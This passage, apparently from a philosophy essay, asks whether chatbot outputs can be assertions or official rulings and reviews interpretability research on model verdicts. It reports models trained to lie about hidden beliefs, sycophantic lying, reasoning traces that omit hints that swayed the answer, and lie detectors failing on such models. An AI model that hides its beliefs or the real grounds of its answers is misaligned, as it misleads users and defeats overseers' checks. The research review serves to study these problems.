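The sanction Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, divide the requirement into three conditions: other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to this. The third condition is harder to meet. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a current model is conscious or cares about anything. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after a button for reporting wrong readings has been pressed enough times. It responds to complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that the complaints sanction it or that it asserts anything about the temperature.

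Toddlers are a problem for this argument. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when her parent asks what she did today seems to be doing something close to asserting. Yet Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for a young child in any robust sense. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the child at least has interests, and that she will soon care whether people believe her. But then the argument depends mostly on whether the speaker has interests and little on sanctions, which brings it close to Smith's claim that nothing matters to a computer.

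Other critics argue that asserting is an act, and that nothing acts without intending something. Williams and Bayne give the example of ants that happen to trace a true sentence about the capital of Chad in the sand, without asserting anything. Some philosophers think language models are in the same position and offer a test based on errors. A police officer who writes down the wrong license plate may have misread it or may be trying to frame the driver, but they think a machine can only work properly or malfunction.

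The test is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one conversation but wrongly in another, where it has been instructed to mislead. "Malfunction" is a poor description of the wrong answer. Critics can say that the goal of misleading came from the instructions and was never the model's own. But a clerk's goals at work also come from other people, and they become hers when she takes them on, perhaps for the salary. So the disagreement is about whether anything in a model resembles taking on a goal. Williams and Bayne point to experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, and showed that altering those states could trigger or interrupt the task. The states do part of what an intention does, but they need not fit with other plans, as a person's intentions must.

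In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations. He takes understanding other minds to be a kind of causal understanding, so he concludes that models cannot understand other minds and therefore cannot perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne answer that theories that demand this much mind-reading may be too strict even for ordinary adult conversation. Rulings seem to require even less mind-reading than conversation does. P. F. Strawson argued in 1964 that acts such as an umpire giving a batter out depend on a convention in a way that ordinary telling does not. A court can dismiss a man's appeal while he is unconscious in a hospital, even if no one intends him to recognize anything.

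### Speaking for someone else

On a rival view, people or companies assert things through their models. Peter Nickel proposed a version in 2013, and Williams and Bayne recount his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter does the talking, but her father is responsible for what she says. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

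Ludwig's account of spokespersons shows how one party's words can commit another. The principal, whom the spokesperson represents, has to authorize her, and the audience has to understand the arrangement and know that she holds the role. If a president's spokesman knowingly passes on the president's lie, the president is the one who has lied. The principal can even be asleep or dead when the spokesperson speaks. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017) describes the same structure in other institutional acts, as when the Senate ratifies a treaty and the United States thereby enters into it.

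This fits a tribunal's or an insurer's model fairly well, but it fits a general chatbot badly because there is often no clear principal. When someone asks a chatbot about a rash and it answers that she has eczema, nobody at the company has seen the answer, and it would be odd to say the company has told her so.

Butlin and Viebahn raise a deeper objection, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A person who reads out someone else's script only relays it. If a model is a proxy only in that sense, it is like a talking clock, and the proxy view leaves out everything that made people wonder about chatbots. A spokesperson who chooses her own words also makes claims about what her principal thinks, and people can hold her to them. But a model could do this only if it had the understanding and answerability that the proxy view was meant to make unnecessary. The view therefore explains the deployer's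 act much better than the model's.

Even the deployer's part gets harder to describe as the model gets more freedom. Ludwig notes that when a spokesperson answers questions on the fly, the principal cannot have intended the specific words, and reporters tend to attribute them to the spokesperson. When a model answers, there may be no one to attribute the words to. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* contends that proxy accounts cannot close this gap in responsibility, because one party owes the responsibility to another, as when someone who receives a promise can hold the promiser to it. The paper concludes that either chatbots do not speak at all or people need a broader notion of responsibility. The gap seems easier to close for official rulings than for a chatbot's casual promises, since a law can name the office that must answer for a ruling.

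### Borderline assertion and pretense

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhere between an answering machine and an adult speaker. Chatbots are useful partly because they are informative. They also seem to switch between stating, asking and storytelling, and they defend or retract their statements when challenged. Because the abilities behind assertion develop piecemeal in children, Williams and Bayne see no reason to expect a sharp line between machines that assert and machines that don't. In their view, the self-correcting thermometer is not a proto-asserter because it cannot explain or defend a reading.

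Cappelen and Dever suggested in 2021 that the usual theories of assertion are too centered on humans, and that a better theory would cover machines. Williams and Bayne object that nobody has yet produced that theory and shown it to be better. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that a speech act can occur in part or to a degree. Their doubt is more persuasive for rulings than for assertions. A toddler may half assert that she went to the zoo, but an appellant needs to know whether his case is over, and something that was only partly a ruling would not tell him. Calling a model a "proto-judge" also suggests that it is developing into a judge. A toddler's "zoo!" is a first step partly because she is on her way to full speech, among adults who correct her and expect more of her as she grows, but a model can have some of the same abilities without developing toward anything further.

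Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that users only pretend that a chatbot asserts things. As Williams and Bayne describe his view, the chatbot is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. Such a game can still convey facts. Someone who says a town lies on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, but the listener learns where the town is.

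Williams and Bayne complain that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Pretense is also a poor account of official letters, because a man who reads that a tribunal has dismissed his appeal, and whose benefits then stop, is not pretending.

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, treats the answer as dependent on what a given theory of speech requires. That may be right about assertion, but whether the appellant's case is closed does not depend on which theory he prefers.

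### Rulings by arrangement

A tribunal can use a model's output to dismiss appeals even if these philosophical questions remain unsettled. Ludwig's distinction between status functions and status roles shows how. A banknote has a status function, because it works as money only if people accept notes of that kind as money. A judge has a status role, which also depends on acceptance but requires her to act intentionally in it. A model without intentions could not hold the role of judge, or even of spokesperson, but its output could still have a status function, just as a banknote does without having intentions.

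Austin's conditions then apply to the arrangement. Someone with power over appeals has to set it up, and the law has to allow that use of the power. The rules must also specify which outputs count as rulings, since the model may produce the same words in a test run. The appellant doesn't have to agree. Ludwig similarly argues that a police spokeswoman keeps her role even when sexist listeners ignore her, because the wider legal system sustains it. An appellant who finds machine rulings absurd has still lost if the registry and the other courts treat the case as closed.

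Since 2025, Wimbledon has used cameras and recorded voices in place of line judges. A recorded "Out!" can end a point there because the organizers have made it count as a ruling, whereas the same recording would not dismiss a batter in a cricket match.

*The limits of artificial intelligence in legal speech* warns that people may mistake AI outputs for binding legal acts, and proposes that only authorized humans should perform such acts. The warning applies to an appellant who mistakes a chatbot's prediction for a ruling. But where a valid arrangement gives the output legal force, people who treat it as binding are not mistaken, even if the arrangement is unwise.

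In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether an emailed order or job offer still counts as one when a model may have written it. Authorship alone can't settle this, since secretaries have long drafted letters that bind their employers. Who allowed the message to be sent, and with what authority, matters more. The law may require more than authorization. In the Pintarich case, an Australian court refused to treat a computer-generated tax letter as a decision because no official had reached one.

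An arrangement also has limits that no legislature can remove. Suppose the tribunal's letter reads, "We have carefully considered your grounds and find them weak. Your appeal is dismissed." The tribunal can give the words of dismissal effect. It may even be able to adopt the finding as its official position without anyone believing it. Ludwig describes a chess club that votes separately on whether a library is central, available at a convenient time and well equipped. A different third of the voters rejects each condition, so each passes by two to one. The club sincerely announces that the library meets all three, although no member thinks so.

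But the club's members did consider the questions. "We have carefully considered your grounds" is a factual claim, and no rule about what counts as a dismissal can make it true. If no official opened the file, only the model could have considered the grounds, and whether it did depends on what happened inside it before it produced the words.

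## Does a model's stated verdict express an assessment inside it?

Researchers can record every number a language model computes in producing a verdict, so they can at least try to check whether the verdict expresses an assessment inside the model. Nobody can look inside a person's head this way to check her claim that she carefully considered an appeal.

### Reading a state inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, each layer passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next, and the last layer's list determines the scores for possible next tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

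A linear readout, also called a probe, turns a hidden state h into a single score. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + ... + wn·hn

To choose the weights, researchers collect hidden states from cases whose labels they already know, such as right and wrong answers. One simple method sets the weights to the average state for right answers minus the average state for wrong ones. The researchers then apply the weights to new cases and check whether right answers score higher.

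Researchers usually grade a readout by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two right answers score 5 and 2, and two wrong answers score 3 and 1. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the readout ranks nearly every pair backwards, so reversing the sign of its scores would make the ranking nearly perfect.

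### Separating the assessment from the words

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, used readouts to separate a model's assessment from the form its answer has to take. They call the internal state the model's "judgment", but "internal assessment" is a safer term because whether the state counts as a judgment is in dispute.

The team, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), ran its main experiments on five models with roughly 7 to 14 billion weights each: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the six datasets tested whether a model could tell right answers from wrong ones: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science exams) and TriviaQA (trivia). The other two tested whether a model could tell if one statement follows from another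 (ANLI) and if a chatbot's reply is safe (BeaverTails).

On the four correctness datasets, each model answered a question, then received the question and its own answer, followed by an instruction such as "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No." The main averages cover 14 combinations of model and dataset, excluding Gemma, which the team added later as a check, and two combinations with too few wrong answers.

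A readout fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before the model was asked to assess it, reached an AUROC of 0.741. One fitted after the request reached 0.812, and one fitted just before the verdict reached 0.818. The request therefore improved the readout, but about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing was there beforehand.

Jang and colleagues then kept each question and proposed answer the same and changed only the instruction. They might tell the model to answer with "Yes" or "No" in one version, and with "True" or "False", "A" or "B", or a full sentence in the other. On the entailment and safety datasets, they also paired ordinary questions with negated ones. For each pair, they subtracted one hidden state from the other. The case was the same, so the difference had to come from the instruction. Across many cases, the differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically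 about eight, which they call the expression subspace.

If E is a matrix with these directions as its columns, then EEᵀw is the part of the readout that lies along them. Removing that part gives the corrected readout:

w − EEᵀw = (I − EEᵀ)w

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves w unchanged.

We can see why this helps in an invented model whose hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model assesses the answer as right and −1 if it assesses it as wrong. The second is 1 if the next word will be "Yes" and −1 if it will be "No". The two numbers always agree under the ordinary question and always disagree under the negated one. Subtracting the averages under the ordinary question therefore gives w = (2, 2), so the readout relies on both numbers equally.

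| Proposed answer | Question | Hidden state | Plain readout | Corrected readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct?" | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | "Correct?" | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
| Right | "Incorrect?" | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect?" | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The paired states differ by (0, 2) for the right answer and (0, −2) for the wrong one. Both differences are entirely in the second number, and we can see this without knowing which answer is right. Removing that direction leaves w = (2, 0), which works under both questions.

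The real models behaved similarly. The verdict's AUROC was 0.788 under the ordinary question and 0.665 when the question was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" To compute an AUROC for a one-word verdict, Jang and colleagues ranked answers by the gap between the scores for the two possible words. The plain readout's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650. The corrected readout reached 0.802, almost the same as the 0.805 of a readout fitted directly on the negated question. The team had found E using negated questions about entailment and safety, so the correction carried over to a question they had not used.

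The verdict and the plain readout had similar averages under negation, but they failed in different models. On trivia, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, with a verdict AUROC of 0.853. Its plain readout fell to 0.174 because the model had switched its words and the readout partly reflected those words. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B often failed to switch its words, so its verdict scored only 0.432, while its plain readout scored 0.684. The corrected readout scored above 0.82 in both models.

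The team also fitted a readout to each model's own "Yes" and "No" verdicts instead of the benchmark's labels, and tested it on cases where a model contradicted itself under negation, for instance by calling the same answer both correct and incorrect. In these cases, even while the model was processing the negated question, the corrected readout matched its verdict on the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953. The models often seem to have kept the same assessment but failed to express it correctly.

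### Where the assessment appears and whether it does anything

The signal appears before the final layers. Jang and colleagues checked five depths, and a quarter of the way through the layers the plain readout reached only about 0.70. Halfway through, it reached 0.786 under the ordinary question and 0.783 under the negated one, so the negation had made almost no difference yet. By three-quarters of the way, the two scores had diverged to 0.818 and 0.756, and at nine-tenths they were 0.813 and 0.632. This fits a process in which the model first assesses the answer and then works out what to say, although the team claims only a separation in the hidden state and does not claim to explain the mechanism.

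A readable state might still have no effect on the verdict, so the team tested for one by adding the readout's direction to the hidden state three-quarters of the way through the layers. Each standard deviation added, measured over the training states along that direction, raised the score of the word meaning "correct" by 2.39 relative to the word meaning "incorrect". At temperature 1, that multiplies the odds of "correct" over "incorrect" by about 11. Adding random directions had almost no effect.

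This is good evidence that the direction affects the verdict, but it is weaker than it sounds. Moving from one unit below normal to one unit above raised the share of "correct" verdicts by only 9.3 percentage points, presumably because the models usually favored one verdict too strongly for the change to reverse it. The effect was also smaller when the models had to answer with letters, at 1.30 per unit when "A" meant correct and 0.46 when "B" did. It was still positive in both cases, which suggests that the direction does more than favor a particular word. However, Jang and colleagues added the original direction, without first removing the part that lies in the expression subspace. At the final layer, that part is about half of the direction (by squared length). They leave it to future work to intervene on the assessment and its expression separately.

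### What else the signal could be

These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model only completes patterns and never evaluates anything. A preference for one word would not explain a signal that still tracks the same answers when "Yes" and "No" are swapped. But a signal can be readable and affect the model's answer without being an assessment of the case.

Suppose an insurance clerk has noticed that claims on typed forms usually qualify and claims on handwritten forms usually don't. A brain scan might find a state that distinguishes typed forms from handwritten ones, predicts the right outcome better than chance, and makes the clerk more likely to answer "Yes". That state would pass every test described so far, but it would be an assessment of the form's appearance, not of the claim.

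For factual questions, familiarity is the obvious counterpart to typing, since models know more about famous people than obscure ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether internal signals of correctness track truth or only show that the model is recalling something. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago's in training text, so a model may wrongly complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". If asked for the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about, it may guess.

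Cheang and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the sentence and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the wrong answer depended on something the model had learned about that person. In a Llama model, standard detection methods distinguished guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on a learned association. Guesses made up 84% of the errors, so a method that detected only recall would do well on an ordinary test of correctness and fail mainly where the model had a confident misconception.

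Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the entailment and safety results, because those tasks don't require the model to recall a fact about someone. Under negation, Jang and colleagues' corrected readout scored 0.827 on entailment and 0.891 on safety. Other shortcuts are possible, such as violent vocabulary in unsafe replies. Fitting the readout to the model's own verdicts rules out the possibility that it tracks only the benchmark's labels, but doesn't show which feature of the case the model responds to.

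### Do readouts work on new kinds of cases?

If a readout has found the model's assessment of truth, it should work on statements unlike the ones used to fit it, and some readouts do. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published readouts with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. It reports that, when trained on comparisons between numbers, readouts from two Llama-2 models were right about Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while the wording-only classifier was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. But a readout trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7% of the time in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.

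Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal that depended on the layer. They trained readouts on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the readouts were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. The readouts worked on both kinds only from the middle layers on. The early readouts had apparently picked up something tied to whether the sentence contained "not".

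Readouts did worse on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, were correct. Even a readout trained on sums of this kind reached only 0.59. They did not measure how well the model answered, so the model may have had no good assessment for the readout to detect. Either way, an appeal with several disputed facts requires more intermediate steps than these sums.

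Other attempts at transfer have had mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that readouts trained on different tasks mostly pointed in nearly unrelated directions and generally failed on one another's tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes readouts of Llama-3.3-70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth or lie they were trained on but missed sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A readout trained on all the kinds worked on all of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model has no general signal of truth, but a readout that needs examples of every kind is little help with a kind nobody anticipated.

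More training data doesn't reliably solve this. In lie-detection experiments, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that adding training examples could make a readout better at detecting familiar lies but worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Lies are a demanding test because a lying model's words should differ from its assessment. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute pointed out that researchers must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just say so by reflex. They therefore trained 13 models whose reasoning traces revealed the hidden belief. One model assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when a user asked directly, it denied having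 any information about the user's gender.

When ordinary models were prompted to lie, the detectors that used hidden states or token probabilities had typical balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the specially trained models, the detectors' balanced accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A second model that read the reasoning traces reached 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that were visible in the traces. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

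The KAIST experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they compare the same case under two instructions and don't rely on one universal direction for truth. But they cover only yes-or-no questions with very short answers, and the largest model in which the team repeated the main result had 32 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The evidence supports the claim that some models form internal assessments of simple cases and sometimes misstate them, but not yet the claim that researchers can read a model's view of a contested insurance claim from its internal states.

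### Do reasoning traces mention what drove the answer?

A reasoning trace looks like an easier way to find out how a model reached its verdict, since anyone can read it. To test whether traces are reliable, researchers record a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the hint is "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it, and researchers check the trace for any mention of that influence.

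Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly by task. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested how often models trained to reason at length mentioned hints that influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mentioned the cues significantly more often than models without this training, so they may still be an improvement.

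Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the average rate across models was 53.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

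These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports elsewhere that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. But the rates vary too much between models for the choice of method to explain the differences, so the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are not a reliable guide to reasoning models in general.

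Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge a hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. But the lower figure is the one that matters for a claimant who receives only the final letter.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider an option and find a good argument for it. The trace would then give the argument that led to the answer and omit only the opinion that prompted the model to look for it. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false explanation. But if the hint were a supervisor's note saying "I would refuse this one", a claimant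 would want to know about it even if the model later found a respectable reason to refuse.

### Can the answer come before the reasons?

Researchers can plant a hint in a prompt to see whether the model's written reasoning leaves it out. They can also read the model's internal activations to see whether the answer was available before the model began to write its reasons.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they fitted a readout to the hidden state at the final colon. The readout predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, such as judging whether a social interaction was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy the most on logical deduction,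 which suggests the models were working out more of the answer as they wrote.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the hidden state toward the opposite answer. This often changed the verdict, and the models wrote reasons to match. In one example, a model judging whether a sentence about sports was plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and used this to support the answer the researchers had pushed it toward. In other cases the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow.

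The push continued at every token the model wrote, so it could have affected each step of the reasoning as well as the initial leaning. The experiment shows that a model can produce false reasons to fit an answer imposed from outside, but not that the state at the colon had already fixed the answer. In another test, Cox and colleagues replaced correct traces with misleading ones. On the anachronism-spotting task, this changed more than half the answers in every model, although the readout at the colon had been nearly perfect. This suggests that the early state is a strong leaning that later reasoning can still change.

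Larger models show a similar dependence on difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. It compared three measures taken partway through the reasoning trace: a readout of the hidden states, the answer the model gave when interrupted and made to answer at once, and a second language model's check for whether the trace had reached an answer. On the easier MMLU questions, the readout and the forced answers were accurate from early on, long before the trace revealed an answer. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together, although GPT-OSS showed some gap.

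Boppana and colleagues call the extra text on easy questions "performative", but a model might write it because it has learned to produce long traces even when it doesn't need them, rather than to put on a show for an audience. Stopping the model once the readout showed high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, and up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond. On hard questions, then, at least some of the writing contributed to the answer.

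An answer that can be read from a model's hidden state may not be one the model has settled on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the hidden state just before the trace first named a wrong candidate. A readout identified the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

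Han and colleagues found the reverse when Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of readout together, so they could not say which made the difference. Their warning casts less doubt on the findings of Cox and colleagues, who took their reading before the model had written any reasons, and on the MMLU findings of Boppana and colleagues. But anyone who claims that a model has decided early still needs to rule out that the readout is only picking up the next few words.

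People also give reasons that were not the real ones. The shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them, but nobody concludes that they had no preference. Similarly, an inaccurate trace is poor evidence of what a model assessed, but it doesn't show that the model assessed nothing. A model is easier to check than a person, though. An insurer can run the same file with and without the supervisor's note and compare the verdicts, but it can't make a clerk forget the note and decide again.

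## Do models' verdicts respond to reasons and standards as judgments should?

An insurer that runs a file through the model with and without the supervisor's note is testing whether the model responds to reasons. Many comparisons between models and people measure only how often the two reach the same verdict.

### Agreement with experts

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, used news websites to examine how much such agreement shows. They gave six models the text of 2,286 homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without explaining what "reliable" meant. The models were released in 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers compared the models' answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites on matters such as accuracy, corrections and disclosure of ownership.

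The models classified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rates unreliable as unreliable, depending on the model. They did worse on reliable outlets. Llama 4 Maverick classified 35% of these as unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%, and this kind of error was most common for right-leaning outlets. On a second expert scale, from Media Bias/Fact Check, the models were often more than 90% accurate at the two extremes, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick classified about three-quarters of medium-credibility outlets as unreliable.

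The team then gave the models only the web address, without the homepage. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls with both false alarms and misses. Gemini's score dropped from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the agreement with NewsGuard therefore didn't require reading the homepage.

Two restaurant inspectors could agree in a similar way if one checked the kitchen and the other read online reviews. Dirty restaurants tend to get bad reviews, so the inspectors' verdicts would mostly match, but they would differ if a popular restaurant's refrigerator broke down. Loru and colleagues suspect that the models are like the inspector who reads reviews.

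One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 50 Italian adults without special training went through the same steps so that their grounds could be compared as well as their verdicts. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and called the outlet reliable or unreliable. Gemini and the participants nearly always put factual accuracy first. Gemini also consistently ranked transparency about ownership among its top three, while the participants rarely chose it and often put it last. They cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Among the 27 outlets that both rated, Gemini rated as unreliable 77% of those that the participants considered reliable.

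The paper concludes that models may rely on word associations and statistical patterns where people apply standards. Sapienza University's announcement of the results, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, says without qualification that the models' verdicts rest on word associations and not on critical reasoning.

The design cannot establish the stronger claim, because Gemini ranked its criteria before it had seen anything of the outlet except the address. The ranking therefore records what the model lists as important, which may differ from what its verdict depends on, just as a reasoning trace may leave out the hint that changed the answer. To find out, someone would have to delete the ownership statement from a page and check whether the verdict changed. The web-address test is better evidence that the verdicts depend partly on reputation. But a journalist who has read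 these outlets for years could also rate many of them by name, and that would not show that she can't evaluate an article.

The human results also fit the proposed contrast poorly. The participants' ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The participants went by tone and polish, while Gemini favored a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. If judging means applying a standard to a case, the criteria Gemini listed were closer to the professional standard than the participants' criteria were.

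### How accuracy can hide contradiction

Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 100 claims, first asking "Does this claim qualify?" and then "Should we refuse this claim?" The model is right about 80 claims under each wording.

It might be wrong about the same 20 claims both times, in which case it never contradicts itself. Or it might be wrong about 20 claims under the first wording and a different 20 under the second. It then contradicts itself on 40 claims, because on a yes-or-no question a right answer and a wrong one always conflict. In general, if n claims go wrong under both wordings,

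contradictions = (20 − n) + (20 − n) = 40 − 2n

If the errors under the two wordings were independent, about 4 of the 20 would coincide and the model would contradict itself on about 32 claims. All of these results are compatible with 80% accuracy. When the model contradicts itself on a claim, the claimant's outcome depends on which question the insurer happened to ask.

Consistency isn't enough either, since a model that found for every claimant under both wordings would never contradict itself. But contradictions limit accuracy. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so a model that contradicts itself on 40% of cases can be right at most 80% of the time across both wordings.

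### One policy, nine questions

A contractor insured for "landscaping" installs an in-ground trampoline, and a child is later injured on it. Whether the policy covers the contractor depends on what ordinary speakers mean by "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a US federal judge, asked chatbots that question in a real case of this kind. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested how stable such answers are.

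They asked about each of 138 insurance scenarios in nine ways. In two versions, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the answer choices given as "yes or no" or "no or yes". In others, they asked whether he was *not* covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was or wasn't. In the last two, they offered the verdicts as options A and B, in either order. The 15 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama models with 70 billion weights, and none was a reasoning model.

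The 15 models and 138 scenarios made 2,070 combinations, and in 2,061 of them (99.6%) the model gave both verdicts among its nine answers. Requiring nine identical verdicts is a severe test. Someone who slipped at random on 5% of the questions would still give both verdicts on about 37% of the scenarios, since 1 − 0.95^9 is about 0.37, but that is far below the models' 99.6%.

Some models' verdicts hardly varied with the scenario. On the plain yes-or-no question, six models gave the same verdict at least 127 times out of 138. A program that always answered "yes" and always picked option A would find the policyholder covered under five of the nine wordings and not covered under the other four. One of the smallest Llama models also split five to four on 129 scenarios, so its split is hard to interpret as uncertainty about coverage.

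GPT-4 did much better. On average, about 7.4 of its nine verdicts agreed, and on 125 scenarios at least seven did. Its verdicts evidently depended on the scenario as well as the wording. Some of the remaining contradictions may also have come from how it expressed its answers, though a policyholder receives only those answers. Jang and colleagues found that a model's internal assessment can stay the same when a question is negated, even if its written answer is wrong.

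Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same scenarios in an earlier survey, and found only weak to moderate correlations. The survey did not use the nine wordings, so it can't show how often people would have contradicted themselves. A question like "Do you disagree with the statement that he is not covered?" would presumably confuse some of them too.

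### When a judge should change its mind

A model that never changed its verdict would pass every test of rewording, but a judge must also consider the parties' arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) starts from this tension. Arguments must be able to change a judge's mind, or the parties have not had a hearing, but a judge who always sides with the better speaker is letting the advocates decide the case.

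The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Together they wrote 1,200 arguments, with each model arguing both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups then read the facts and one argument from each side and named a winner. Some of these set-ups used the same model but allowed it more or less reasoning.

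Since these cases have no agreed right answer, the measure of persuadability depends on who argued:

p = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of cases that each of two advocates won against the other in n trials. The advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so the merits should cancel out. If the judge ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time and p would be close to 0. If one advocate won 75 trials out of 100, p would be 0.25, and if it won all 100, p would be 0.5.

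Averaged over all pairs of advocates, p ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the less persuadable judges.

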